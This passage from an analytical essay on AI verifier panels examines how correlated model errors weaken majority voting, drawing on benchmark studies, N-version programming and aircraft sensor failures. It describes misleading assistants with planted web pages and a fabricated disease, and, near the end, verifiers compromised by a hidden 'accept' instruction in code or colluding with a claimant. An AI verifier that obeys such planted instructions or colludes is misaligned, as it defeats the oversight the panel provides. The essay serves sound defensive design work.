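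Kohli then tried to improve the panel's accuracy by combining the same votes differently. At least one judge was right on 94.9% of the MNLI items, so the difficulty was telling which judge was right. Weighting each judge by its accuracy on other labelled items raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes without an answer key, lowered it to 70.7%. This method is easily misled when judges agree on wrong answers, because it infers accuracy from agreement.

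A third method gave less weight to judges whose errors correlated with the others'. It raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1%, which closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting, but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. The other two methods were steadier, but neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any test. A panel of three has even less to gain from reweighting, because any sensible weights reduce to an equal vote or to following one member.

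### Clear claims and panels of three

Reasonable people can disagree about whether the man with the guitar is a musician. By design, a third of Kohli's items were the ones that human labellers disagreed about most, and an "error" on such an item may only mean siding with a minority of people. Most of the items that all nine judges got wrong came from this group. All nine were wrong on 36 of the 333 most contested items (10.8%), but on only five of the 334 least contested (1.5%). Unanimous errors will therefore probably be less common than the overall rate of 5.1% when claims are well worded.

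However, ambiguity doesn't account for most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes, a mean correlation of about 0.30. Of the four tests, the correlation was highest on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers. In Kohli's simulation, differences in item difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI. This doesn't rule out Han's explanation that some items mislead nearly every model, because models can get an item wrong even when people agree on it.

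People's errors were less alike. Each item had 100 human labels, and ten drawn at random were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the test. This comparison favours people, since the right answer was defined as the one most people gave.

A smaller panel loses fewer votes to shared errors but is still far from independent. Among the 84 ways to choose three of the nine judges, the average trio had 1.69 effective votes on MNLI, and the best had 1.95. These figures don't determine a two-of-three error rate, but in the earlier examples with a correlation of 0.39, a two-of-three panel accepted roughly three to five times as many false claims as independent verifiers would. A real panel could plausibly show a similar increase if errors are about as correlated when they are rarer. RewardBench provides some evidence that they are, because its judges made far fewer errors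 than on MNLI and those errors were at least as correlated.

### When two models are both wrong

If the verifiers derive a value instead of approving one, a designer needs to know both how correlated their errors are and how often their wrong answers match.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, their answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

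These figures weaken the case for hiding the claimed value from verifiers, because the calculation behind it assumed that wrong answers were spread evenly over ten values. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, two models' errors matched as often as they would if there were only two or three wrong answers to choose from.

More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often. In a statistical model fitted to the HELM data, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of the questions that both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agree on about 74%. Sharing a developer adds only 2 percentage points. In the Hugging Face data, agreement rises by about 5 points when both models are more accurate, nearly 7 when they share a developer, and nearly 8 when they share a base architecture.

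Kim and colleagues establish this association but not its cause. One possible cause is that better models no longer make the easy mistakes, so the questions they still get wrong are those with an especially tempting wrong answer. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, because every model that gave the true answer would be marked as making the same mistake. A third possibility is that models trained on similar data may be converging on the same beliefs, and only this would make accurate models a worse choice for a panel. Whatever the cause, replacing three weak verifiers with three strong ones would make errors less frequent, but the remaining errors would be more likely to match.

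Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A designer who looked only at who developed each model would have counted them as two independent verifiers.

The researchers also used one model's answers as the key for marking another's. This overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than the marker, because any wrong answer the two shared was marked correct. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same developer. A panel has the same problem when the claim was written by a model similar to its verifiers.

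In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés suited job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. For pairs of models from different companies, both of average accuracy, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Errors in the human ratings account for part of this correlation, because when a human rating is too low, every model appears to have rated the résumé too high.

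### Voting where no test can settle the answer

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether more votes make answers more truthful when the answers can't be checked automatically. For each yes/no question, the researchers took 25 answers from each of five open-weight models, ranging from the small Gemma-3-4B to the much larger Qwen3-235B, for a total of 125 votes. The questions covered common sense, facts from short texts, the yes/no part of Humanity's Last Exam, and forecasts of events that happened after the models' training data ended.

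Combining the models' votes was not consistently more accurate than taking a single answer from one model. This was true of all five methods tested, including a simple majority and weighting by the models' stated confidence. Weighting by confidence didn't help because models were often confident in wrong answers, and their confidence was correlated with agreement between models about as strongly as with accuracy.

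Two of the four tests provide little evidence about correlated errors. The models did no better than chance on the forecasts, so they probably had no knowledge for a vote to combine. On Humanity's Last Exam they were right only 5.7% of the time, and Condorcet's theorem predicts that voting lowers accuracy at that level even if the voters are independent. The common-sense and factual questions are a fairer test of the panel's value, but no method gave a reliable gain on those either.

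In a further experiment, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was right, but some pairs of models still agreed more than chance predicts, with a Cohen's kappa as high as 0.35. Kappa discounts agreement that comes from how often each model picks each letter, so a shared preference for the letter A wouldn't explain this. Something in the strings must have led the models to the same choice. This is a good argument for letting verifiers abstain in high-stakes checks, because models forced to vote on a claim that the evidence can't settle may agree anyway.

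Taking repeated votes from one model adds very little. In one experiment, raising the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

### A jury that did better

The most favourable evidence comes from mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write twelve solutions to each problem and compared ways of picking one. Self-consistency picks the answer that Qwen gave most often. Another method has Qwen score its own solutions and picks the highest-scoring one. In the jury method, three other models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solve the problem once, without seeing Qwen's solutions or each other's. This method picks the solution whose answer matches the most jurors' answers, and ties go to the answer that Qwen gave more often.

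Liu also tested a stronger jury of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. The last column shows how often at least one of the twelve solutions was right, which is the highest score any method could reach.

| Benchmark (problems) | Self-consistency | Qwen scores its own | Jury of three | Stronger jury | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics (30) | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
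| OlympiadBench, olympiad problems (674) | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 73.7% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics (500) | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 98.6% |
| GPQA, graduate science (198) | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge (1,000) | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 46.6% | 48.9% |

The jury scored highest in every row. On MATH-500, it also beat three of four models trained specifically to judge solutions, and scored one point above the fourth, a gap that could be due to chance. The largest gain, 20 points on AIME 2024, amounts to six problems. OlympiadBench is better evidence because its gain of about seven points was measured on 674 problems. The gain on GPQA could be due to chance.

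In an earlier test, reported in Naik's *Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation* (2024), agreement between models raised precision, the share of accepted content that was correct, from 73.1% to 93.9% with two models and 95.6% with three. Because the test had only 78 cases, the uncertainty ranges for two and three models overlap almost completely, so it can't show that the third model helped.

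### Do wrong answers scatter?

Liu says the jury succeeds because independently trained models err differently, so their votes are spread across different wrong answers but add up on the right one. This explanation combines two ideas that a designer should keep separate: models may err on different problems, or they may err on the same problems but give different wrong answers.

Liu's own measurements don't suggest that the jurors made mistakes on unusually different problems. The table compares their error correlations with Kohli's and gives the formula's number of effective votes for a panel of three.

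| Panel | Mean error correlation | Effective votes out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli's judges, AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| Kohli's judges, MNLI | 0.39 | 1.7 |
| Kohli's judges, RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.6 |
| Liu's models from different companies | 0.47 | 1.5 |
| Liu's models from one company | 0.52 | 1.5 |
| One model answering repeatedly | 0.68 | 1.3 |

The errors of the newer models in Liu's experiment were, if anything, more correlated than those of Kohli's older models, although the tasks differed. The two studies reach opposite conclusions partly because they make different comparisons. Liu compares the jury mainly with one model answering repeatedly, whose errors have a correlation of 0.68, while Kohli compares the panel with its best member. Liu acknowledges that voting doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems,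 a majority vote of four models was right 90.9% of the time, and the best of the four was right 93.3% of the time.

Scattered answers could account for more of the difference. In competition mathematics a wrong answer can be almost any number, so two models that both get a problem wrong often give different answers. Four models answering the 30 AIME 2024 problems directly were never unanimous on a wrong answer. The evidence is mixed on easier problems. Liu reports that 78% of wrong answers on MATH-500 matched the most common wrong answer to the same problem. That figure may be inflated, because when only one model errs, its answer is automatically the most common wrong one. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues avoid this by counting only problems on which several models erred, and on the MATH benchmark the models still converged on one wrong answer in 53% of those cases. Hiding the claimed value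 would therefore stop perhaps half of these shared errors from forming a quorum, or more if the claimant had made a different mistake.

Liu also compared three different models with three answers from one model, holding average accuracy equal. The three different models scored 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, across panels of two to four, the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points. Most of the direct evidence that diversity itself causes the gain comes from AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems.

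Scattering probably helps a panel that derives numbers, but it can't help one that votes on whether to accept a stated claim, because every wrong acceptance is the same vote. Kohli's tests had two or three possible answers, so they are a better guide to that kind of check.

### How often unanimous panels are wrong

Liu's results for four models answering directly show how much the value of unanimity depends on the task. In the HumanEval+ row, programs count as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on a shared set of inputs, about 25 per problem.

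| Panel and test | Share of items with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Four models, MATH-500 | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| Four models, HumanEval+ | 89.6% | 95.2% |
| Four models, OlympiadBench | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| Nine judges, MNLI | 31.9% | 90.9% |
| Four models, GPQA | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| Four models, MMLU-Pro | 48.0% | 70.2% |

The HumanEval+ row is the most relevant to the software company. On 147 of 164 problems, all four models wrote programs that behaved identically on the shared inputs, and about seven of those still failed further tests. On the other 17, where the programs behaved differently, only 52.9% of the chosen programs passed.

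The two lowest figures need some caution. GPQA's comes from just 26 unanimous answers, six of them marked wrong. Liu read those six and found that two were right but in a form the marking program didn't recognise. In a third, all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key had the same quantity per gram, which many chemists wouldn't call an error. But another was a clear shared mistake, in which all four models set up a particle accelerator problem in the same wrong way and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

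The MMLU-Pro scores may also be wrong. The benchmark's questions have up to ten options, so twelve random guesses would include the right answer at least 72% of the time, yet Qwen's twelve solutions included it only 48.9% of the time. Either Qwen repeated the same wrong answer almost every time or the marking program misread many answers. If the program misread them, the panel's unanimous answers were right more often than the reported 70.2%.

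Liu also uses benchmark results to test the kind of theory that Han tested only on simulated votes. Liu uses the same beta distribution for problem difficulty and adds the chance that models which err give the same wrong answer. The formula uses the models' accuracy, error correlation and spread of wrong answers to predict how often all four will agree on a wrong answer. Across seven benchmarks, its predictions were off by an average of 0.9 percentage points. The prediction was close on MATH-500 (0.6% predicted, 0.4% observed), but on OlympiadBench the observed rate of 4.0% was nearly double the predicted 2.2%. A designer could use such a formula for a first estimate, but an error of that size would matter in a high-stakes check.

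### How often models split on real claims

Unlike benchmark questions, the claims people want checked usually have no answer key. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov (2026) gave five AI systems 1,000 claims from users of the fact-checking platform Lenz in the spring. All five gave the same verdict on 328. Two of the five were Gemini 3 Pro with and without web search, so the panel had only four distinct models.

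Lenz replaced that panel in an August edition of *Beyond Benchmarks*, which used Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. All of them could search the web. Each rated every claim as true, mostly true, mixed, mostly false or false, with no option to abstain. On the 997 claims with a full set of verdicts, the votes fell as follows:

| Result | Claims | Share |
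|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 365 | 37% |
| One dissented | 246 | 25% |
| Two dissented | 274 | 27% |
| No verdict had three votes | 112 | 11% |

Much of this disagreement was about degree. On 400 claims, the verdicts differed by only one step, such as "true" and "mostly true". They differed by two or more steps on 232 claims (23%), and 34 claims received both a "true" and a "false" verdict. But a single step can decide a high-stakes check. If the claim that strangers can't read customer data is only "mostly true", the company shouldn't release the change. A designer who uses a graded scale has to decide in advance which grades count as acceptance.

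The split rate also affects the cost of running a panel. On average, a pair of these models gave the same label to 63% of claims. A panel that called its third verifier only when the first two labels differed would need it on about 37% of claims, compared with 9.5% for independent verifiers with a 5% error rate. The models would split less often if they had only two possible votes.

The models' stated confidence helped predict disagreement. Their verdicts were two or more steps apart on 3% of claims when every model rated its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10, and on 54% when at least one rated its confidence at 6 or below. The claims had no answer key, so these results don't show whether the confident, agreeing models were right.

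Lenz has a commercial reason to publicise disagreement, because a fact-checking service is more attractive if people doubt a single model's answer. It also supplied the claims and reworded them before the test. Lenz tried to stop the models from using its own website as a source, but in 10 of the 5,000 runs a model cited Lenz's published verdict on the claim it was judging. The company has released the verdicts for every claim, so others can repeat the count. Claude Fable 5 returned no valid verdict on 145 claims, so Lenz sent them to Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded the answers under Fable 5's name, a substitution that would matter in any panel's records.

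## Choosing verifiers that fail for different reasons

Measured correlations show that choosing three models from three developers does little to keep them from making the same errors. A better method is to list what the verifiers have in common, then replace at least one with something that doesn't share those traits.

### What verifiers can share

Any two verifiers can form a quorum of two, so a designer needs to go through this list for each of the three pairs.

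| Shared by two verifiers | Error it causes | How it would show | What separates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model lineage, such as a common base model | Both misread the same code in the same way | Matching wrong answers on unrelated test claims | A model whose wrong answers don't match |
| Training data | Both believe the same misconception | The same false fact from both, with no source supplied | A verifier that doesn't rely on memory, such as a test or a database |
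| Instructions | Both check the wrong thing or skip the same page | Both votes change when the instructions do | Separately written instructions for the same claim |
| Retrieved sources | Both believe the same false document | Both sets of reasons cite it | A source the claimant can't edit, or the live system |
| Tools | A faulty search hides the same file from both | The same empty result in both logs | A different tool, or reading the files directly |
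| Provider | An outage or a silent model update affects both | Votes go missing or change on the same day | Separate providers and access routes |
| A relationship with the claimant | Both find the claimant's mistake convincing | More wrong acceptances for that claimant than for others | Verifiers unrelated to the claimant |

The claimant is on the list because a model that writes a false claim may make the very mistake that related models overlook. Suppose a model wrote the company's new code and one of the three verifiers belongs to the same family. That verifier accepts half of the author's false claims, while the other two accept 5% each, all independently. The panel's false acceptance rate is then

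0.05² + 0.5 × (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.05

so one related verifier cancels the entire benefit of voting. If two of them are related to the author, the third can be outstanding and still lose the vote.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers encountered this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and a voter takes the majority output. Its advocates expected independently written programs to fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

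Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. They put each finished program through a different set of 200 acceptance tests, to avoid filtering out common faults. They then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

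Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, with a test statistic of 100.51. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject it at the 99% level.

Their published counts also show what voting would have achieved. The figures for trios in this table are averages over all 2,925 possible trios of the programs.

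| Result per million inputs | Observed | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of the 27 programs fail | 1,255 | about 127 |
| A single program fails, on average | 702 | 702 |
| At least two programs in a trio fail | 37 | about 1 |

Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 19, but it would have reduced them by a factor of more than 600 if the failures had been independent.

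Programmers at different universities still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. Program 7, from Virginia, failed on 71 inputs, and programs 12 and 14, both from Irvine, also failed on all 71. A panel of those three would have done no better than program 7 alone. Some programmers had made the same mistake. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Other faults looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, but the same inputs triggered them. Reviewers looking for matching mistakes in the code would have missed those faults.

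Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that nobody had shown this experimentally. It also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities that rejected independence too. In that study, a single program failed on 0.6% of inputs and a vote of three failed on 0.02%, roughly twice what independence would predict. That excess is much smaller than in the first experiment, so the effect of shared errors evidently varies a lot between tasks.

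Another objection was that a vote gives a wrong result only if the failing programs produce the same wrong output. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no result has also failed. They are surely right about an interceptor, but the critics have a point about a panel that derives a value, because wrong answers that differ from each other don't form a quorum.

Students wrote these programs, the longest was about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. The experiment can't supply an error rate for AI verifiers, but it is strong evidence that separate authorship alone doesn't make errors independent. The question is relevant again because language models have made it easy to generate many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to do so. Butler and Finelli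 concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low.

### Two frozen sensors and a correct third

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 carrying 109 people was climbing out of Bilbao when its nose pitched down and the co-pilot couldn't stop it. Two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors had frozen. These sensors are small vanes that turn with the airflow to measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle is too large, the wing stalls, so the flight computers push the nose down when the measured angle passes a limit.

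Germany's air accident investigator, the BFU (2015), set out in its interim report how the computers combine the three readings:

1. They calculate the mean of the three angles.
2. They compare each angle with that mean and reject a sensor that differs from it by more than a set threshold.
3. As long as neither sensor 1 nor sensor 2 has been rejected, they fly the aircraft on those two alone.

Sensor 1 froze at 4.2 degrees and sensor 2 at 4.6. Suppose the true angle later fell to 1 degree and sensor 3 measured it correctly. The mean of the three readings would be 3.27 degrees. The frozen sensors would differ from it by 0.93 and 1.33 degrees and the working sensor by 2.27. Because the calculation measures agreement and the frozen sensors nearly agree, the working sensor's deviation would be the first to cross any threshold.

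The limit falls as the aircraft flies faster. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the limit was 4.2 degrees and the computers' frozen value was 0.3 degrees above it, so the computers pitched the nose down. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled his sidestick all the way back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, after losing roughly 4,000 feet.

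The computers rejected sensor 3 about a minute after the dive began. The frozen pair didn't need to outvote it to cause the dive, because sensor 3 had no influence on the controls while the other two agreed. The rejection did harm afterwards, because the aircraft's fault display wrongly identified sensor 3 as the faulty one. At the technicians' suggestion, the crew switched off the unit that processed sensor 3's readings, which changed nothing, and then switched it back on.

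The technicians looked at the angles themselves and told the crew that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. Switching off the second unit left the computers without the two sources they needed, so the flight controls changed to a mode without the stall protection. The captain no longer had to hold the stick back, and the aircraft landed safely.

All three sensors had the same part number. The manufacturer found no damage or defect that explained the blockage, but according to a later proposed US rule, certain sensors appeared more susceptible to adverse environmental conditions. The final rule required airlines to replace them. An earlier US directive followed a flight on which all the sensors were blocked during the climb, so their readings could have agreed with each other while being wrong.

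The same fault can cause the opposite error. In 2008 an XL Airways Germany A320 crashed into the Mediterranean during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. According to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French investigators, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight and never moved again. The Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the final report attributes this to water from a rinse three days earlier, which had frozen inside them. The crew deliberately slowed down to test the stall protection, but it never activated because the frozen sensors still showed a normal cruising angle. Sensor 3 did set off a stall warning, but by then the aircraft was at 99 knots and the crew couldn't recover. The investigators also blamed the crew's lack of training for such flights.

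The stall warning got through because one sensor could raise it alone. An AI panel that escalates split votes gives a dissenting verifier the same power. The person who reviews a split vote should see what each verifier found, as Lufthansa's technicians did, and not just which one disagreed.

### Planted pages and invented diseases

Verifiers that search the web can share a false source even if they have nothing else in common. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, published a page on his own website about which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs, and named himself as a champion. Futurism reports that within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the false claim, while Anthropic's Claude did not. The chatbots sometimes noted that the page might be a joke, so Germain added that it was not satire, and they then seemed to treat it as serious.

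A panel of these three assistants, from three companies, would have accepted the claim by two votes to one. Requiring all three to agree would have stopped it. But Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone had searched for the subject before. Germain's page therefore had almost no competition. High-stakes claims can be just as obscure. For example, there may be only one web page about a small supplier's security certificate, probably written by the supplier.

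In another case, a researcher in Gothenburg invented an eye disease called bixonimania and posted fake papers about it. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot among the assistants that accepted it as real. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, in April 2024 Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. If these three had been asked to verify the claim that bixonimania is a real disease, all three would have approved it, so requiring unanimity would not have caught the error.

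The papers contained obvious signs that they were fake. They referred to "Star Trek" and "The Simpsons", and AI Central notes that the listed author worked at a made-up university in "Nova City, California". Yet a peer-reviewed article in the journal *Cureus* cited one of them, and the journal later retracted the article. A verifier that only looked for support in a peer-reviewed journal would have found this article and counted it as support.

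These are reports of individual answers, so they don't measure how often such a panel would fail. The answers also change. In 2026, ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was probably a made-up label, then said a few days later that it was real, according to Futurism. Even its first answer would have been outvoted two to one if Gemini and Copilot had still accepted the disease. These cases do show that someone who can add material to the verifiers' sources can mislead verifiers without controlling any of them.

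### Replacing one model with a test

One remedy is to give one of the three votes to a proof checker, an executed test, an authoritative database or a person. In the earlier example, an outdated access list misleads every model on 2% of false claims. If one model is replaced with a test that has the same error rates (5% on false claims and 10% on true ones) but doesn't use the list, the test's errors are independent of the models'.

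| Panel | Rule | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | Any two | 0.0227 | 0.028 |
| Two models and the test | Any two | 0.0238 | 0.028 |
| Two models and the test | The test and at least one model | 0.0040 | 0.109 |
| Three verifiers with no shared cause | Any two | 0.00725 | 0.028 |

Under the ordinary rule, adding the test makes the panel slightly worse. The two remaining models can still outvote the test by accepting the same false claim, so even a test that caught every false claim would leave the false-acceptance rate at 0.0209. One verifier that fails for different reasons is therefore not enough in a two-of-three panel. Either all three verifiers must fail for different reasons from one another, or the panel must require the acceptance of the one that differs.

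Making the test compulsory gives it a veto, which cuts false acceptances to about a sixth but raises false rejections to 10.9%. If the test never rejected a true claim, false rejections would be 1%. A designer should therefore find out how often a test rejects true claims before giving it a veto.

### When a replaced vote matters

*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) reports a similar limit from an experiment with real models. Seven models wrote 3,241 programs for 463 problems, and seven other models voted on whether each program was correct, without running it. Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of a partial test, which ran the first 20% of the problem's checks. The full set of checks determined whether a program was correct.

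Replacing one vote can change the result only if the majority won by one vote. With seven judges that means a four-to-three split, which happened on 16.2% of the programs. With three judges it means two to one. Shu tested all 35 possible trios of the seven judges. In every trio, the replacement improved accuracy on split votes by 6.5 to 16.1 percentage points and changed nothing on unanimous ones. It could not fix 370 of the seven-judge panel's 569 errors, because those votes weren't close.

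Adding the test to the panel barely changed the effective number of votes, from 2.61 to 2.57. The test's errors were about as correlated with the judges' errors (0.31) as the judges' were with each other (0.28), and the test was less accurate on programs the panel disagreed on. A different method of checking can still fail on the same hard cases. On another set of problems, the correlation between the test's errors and the judges' was close to zero, so a designer can't assume either result.

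Shu's best rule let the test decide every close vote, which raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. The test alone, at 87.6%, and the best single judge, at 87.2%, did better still. That looks like an argument for abolishing the panel. But accuracy treats both kinds of error alike, and about 80% of the programs were correct, which rewards a lenient judge. Separating the two errors, using Shu's published rates, almost reverses the ranking:

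| Method | Accuracy | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven judges | 82.4% | about 42% | about 12% |
| Seven judges, test decides close votes | 85.6% | about 47% | about 6% |
| Best single judge | 87.2% | about 56% | about 2% |
| Partial test alone | 87.6% | about 63% | 0% |

More accurate methods accepted more wrong programs. Letting the test decide the close votes saved about 140 correct programs from rejection, but also raised the number of wrong programs accepted from about 60 to about 96. A company that fears a data leak far more than a delay would be worse off with that result.

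Shu's test could accept wrong programs but never reject a correct one, because a program that passes every check must pass the first 20% of them. A designer with such a test should block any claim that fails it and let the other verifiers decide on claims that pass. On Shu's panel, this rule would never accept a wrong program that the judges alone would have rejected, or reject a correct one that they would have accepted. Few real tests are quite so one-sided, since test suites contain bugs too.

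Shu also sent every model request through a single gateway, so a fault there could have affected all seven judges. Some judges came from the same companies as the models that wrote the programs, and Shu found a measurable same-provider effect.

### Checking the sources before counting

For claims that rest on documents, a verifier can check whether a cited passage supports the answer. Grainulation's *Verify, Then Vote* (2026) tested this with five small models running on one computer. Each model searched Wikipedia or research abstracts, answered a question and cited up to three passages. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then received one passage and one sentence stating the answer, and judged whether the passage supported that sentence. The method started with the majority answer and could switch only to an answer with a supporting passage.

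On 1,000 questions, the rule raised accuracy from 77.1% with a simple vote to 85.0%. It corrected 91 wrong answers and made 12 right ones wrong. It could not correct the 79 questions on which none of the five models was right. Part of the gain came from breaking ties in a fixed way instead of at random, as the simple vote did.

Grainulation decided in advance that the rule should spoil no more than 5% of the right answers on questions where the models disagreed. It spoiled 3.2%, but allowing for chance, the true rate could have been 5.5%, so the rule failed. A revised rule kept the majority answer if any passage supported it. It passed when tested with five new models on the same questions, correcting 73 answers and spoiling three. Because Grainulation designed the revision after seeing the first results and reused the questions, the revised rule still needs a test on new questions.

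Most of the corrections depended on the cited passages. When the researchers removed these passages or replaced them with unrelated text, 76 of the 91 corrections disappeared. However, when Sonnet chose among the answers itself, it was right on 93.9% of the disputed questions, compared with 86.5% for the rule, and it cost less. The rule's advantage is that it leaves a record. Anyone can see which passage caused a switch, and can try another rule on the saved checks without calling a model again. That record may justify some loss of accuracy in a high-stakes decision, but 7 points is a lot to lose.

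### What an acceptance leaves unchecked

Grainulation illustrates the method's limit with a passage that calls Sydney the capital of Australia. The passage supports the answer "Sydney", so the check passes, even though the capital is Canberra. Every alternative to a model similarly misses some errors.

| Verifier | What its acceptance establishes | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the statement means what the claim means, and whether the assumptions hold |
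| Executed test | The system behaved correctly on the inputs tried | All other inputs, and differences between the test system and the live one |
| Authoritative database | The record matches the claim | Whether the record is correct and up to date |
| Source check | The passage supports the claim | Whether the passage is true |
| Person | A competent reader found no fault | What the reader didn't look at or didn't know |

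Formal proof is in one sense the strongest of these, because a proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, but someone has to translate the claim into formal language first. Grainulation used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that its rule never replaces a right answer with a wrong one unless a source check backed the wrong answer. This doesn't prove that the rule is safe, because the source could be false or Sonnet could have misread it.

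When a language model translates a claim into a formal statement, the proof checker's vote can repeat the model's mistake. If the model leaves the diagnostic page out of the statement about the company's software, for example, the checker correctly confirms a statement that covers only the other pages. The same can happen when a model writes a test. To keep these votes independent, someone unconnected with the other verifiers has to write the statement or the test.

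### Three verifiers for the customer-data claim

The company's claim is that no request from outside its network returns a customer record without a valid login. Three models reading the same code and the same access list would share at least four causes of error. A better panel might be:

- A *scan*, in which a program outside the network requests every page without logging in and looks for customer records. It takes its list of pages from the running server, not from the documentation.
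- A *model* unrelated to the one that wrote the code. It reads the code and the access list, and looks for a request that would break the claim.
- A *security engineer*, who reads the live network and login settings and hasn't seen the other results.

The outdated access list can now mislead only the model. A misconception about how the login code works might mislead the model and perhaps the engineer, but not the scan, which only checks whether a record comes back. The scan and the engineer could still fail for the same reason if the engineer relied on the scan's list of pages, so the engineer should make a separate one. If a shared list misled both of them on 1% of false claims, the panel's false acceptance rate under the any-two rule would rise from 0.7% to about 1.5%.

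A single real customer record refutes the claim, so a scan that finds one should block the release even if the model and the engineer both accept the claim. If the scan misses 5% of leaks and never raises a false alarm, and the other two verifiers have the usual error rates, the panel accepts about 0.5% of false claims and rejects 1% of true ones.

Those figures depend heavily on the scan. If it were as weak as Shu's partial test, which passed about 63% of wrong programs, the panel would accept 6.1% of false claims, more than a single model would accept alone. Until the company has measured the scan on builds with known leaks, it should not count a pass as a vote and should require both the model and the engineer to accept. Even with a scan that weak, the false acceptance rate would then be about 0.16%. This rule would also hold up about 19% of sound releases.

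## Collusion, compromised verifiers and repeated submissions

The panel of a scan, a model and an engineer guards against different honest mistakes, but it offers less protection if someone controls one of the votes. A *compromised verifier* is one whose vote an adversary controls, or which votes to serve a goal other than the truth. For example, someone might steal the account through which the company calls one of its models, or hide an instruction to accept in a code comment that the model reads. *Collusion* is coordination between verifiers, or between a verifier and the claimant, to produce a vote regardless of whether the claim is true.

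### One compromised verifier

If one verifier always accepts, a two-of-three panel stops fewer false claims than a single honest verifier would. The panel then accepts a false claim whenever either honest member does, which happens for 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975 of false claims. If the compromised verifier always rejects, a claim passes only when both honest members accept it, and the panel rejects 0.19 of true claims.

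In this table, compromised verifiers accept every false claim and reject every true one, which is the worst they can do.

| Compromised verifiers | Two of three: false acceptance | Two of three: false rejection | Three of three: false acceptance | Three of three: false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00725 | 0.028 | 0.000125 | 0.271 |
| One | 0.0975 | 0.19 | 0.0025 | 1 |
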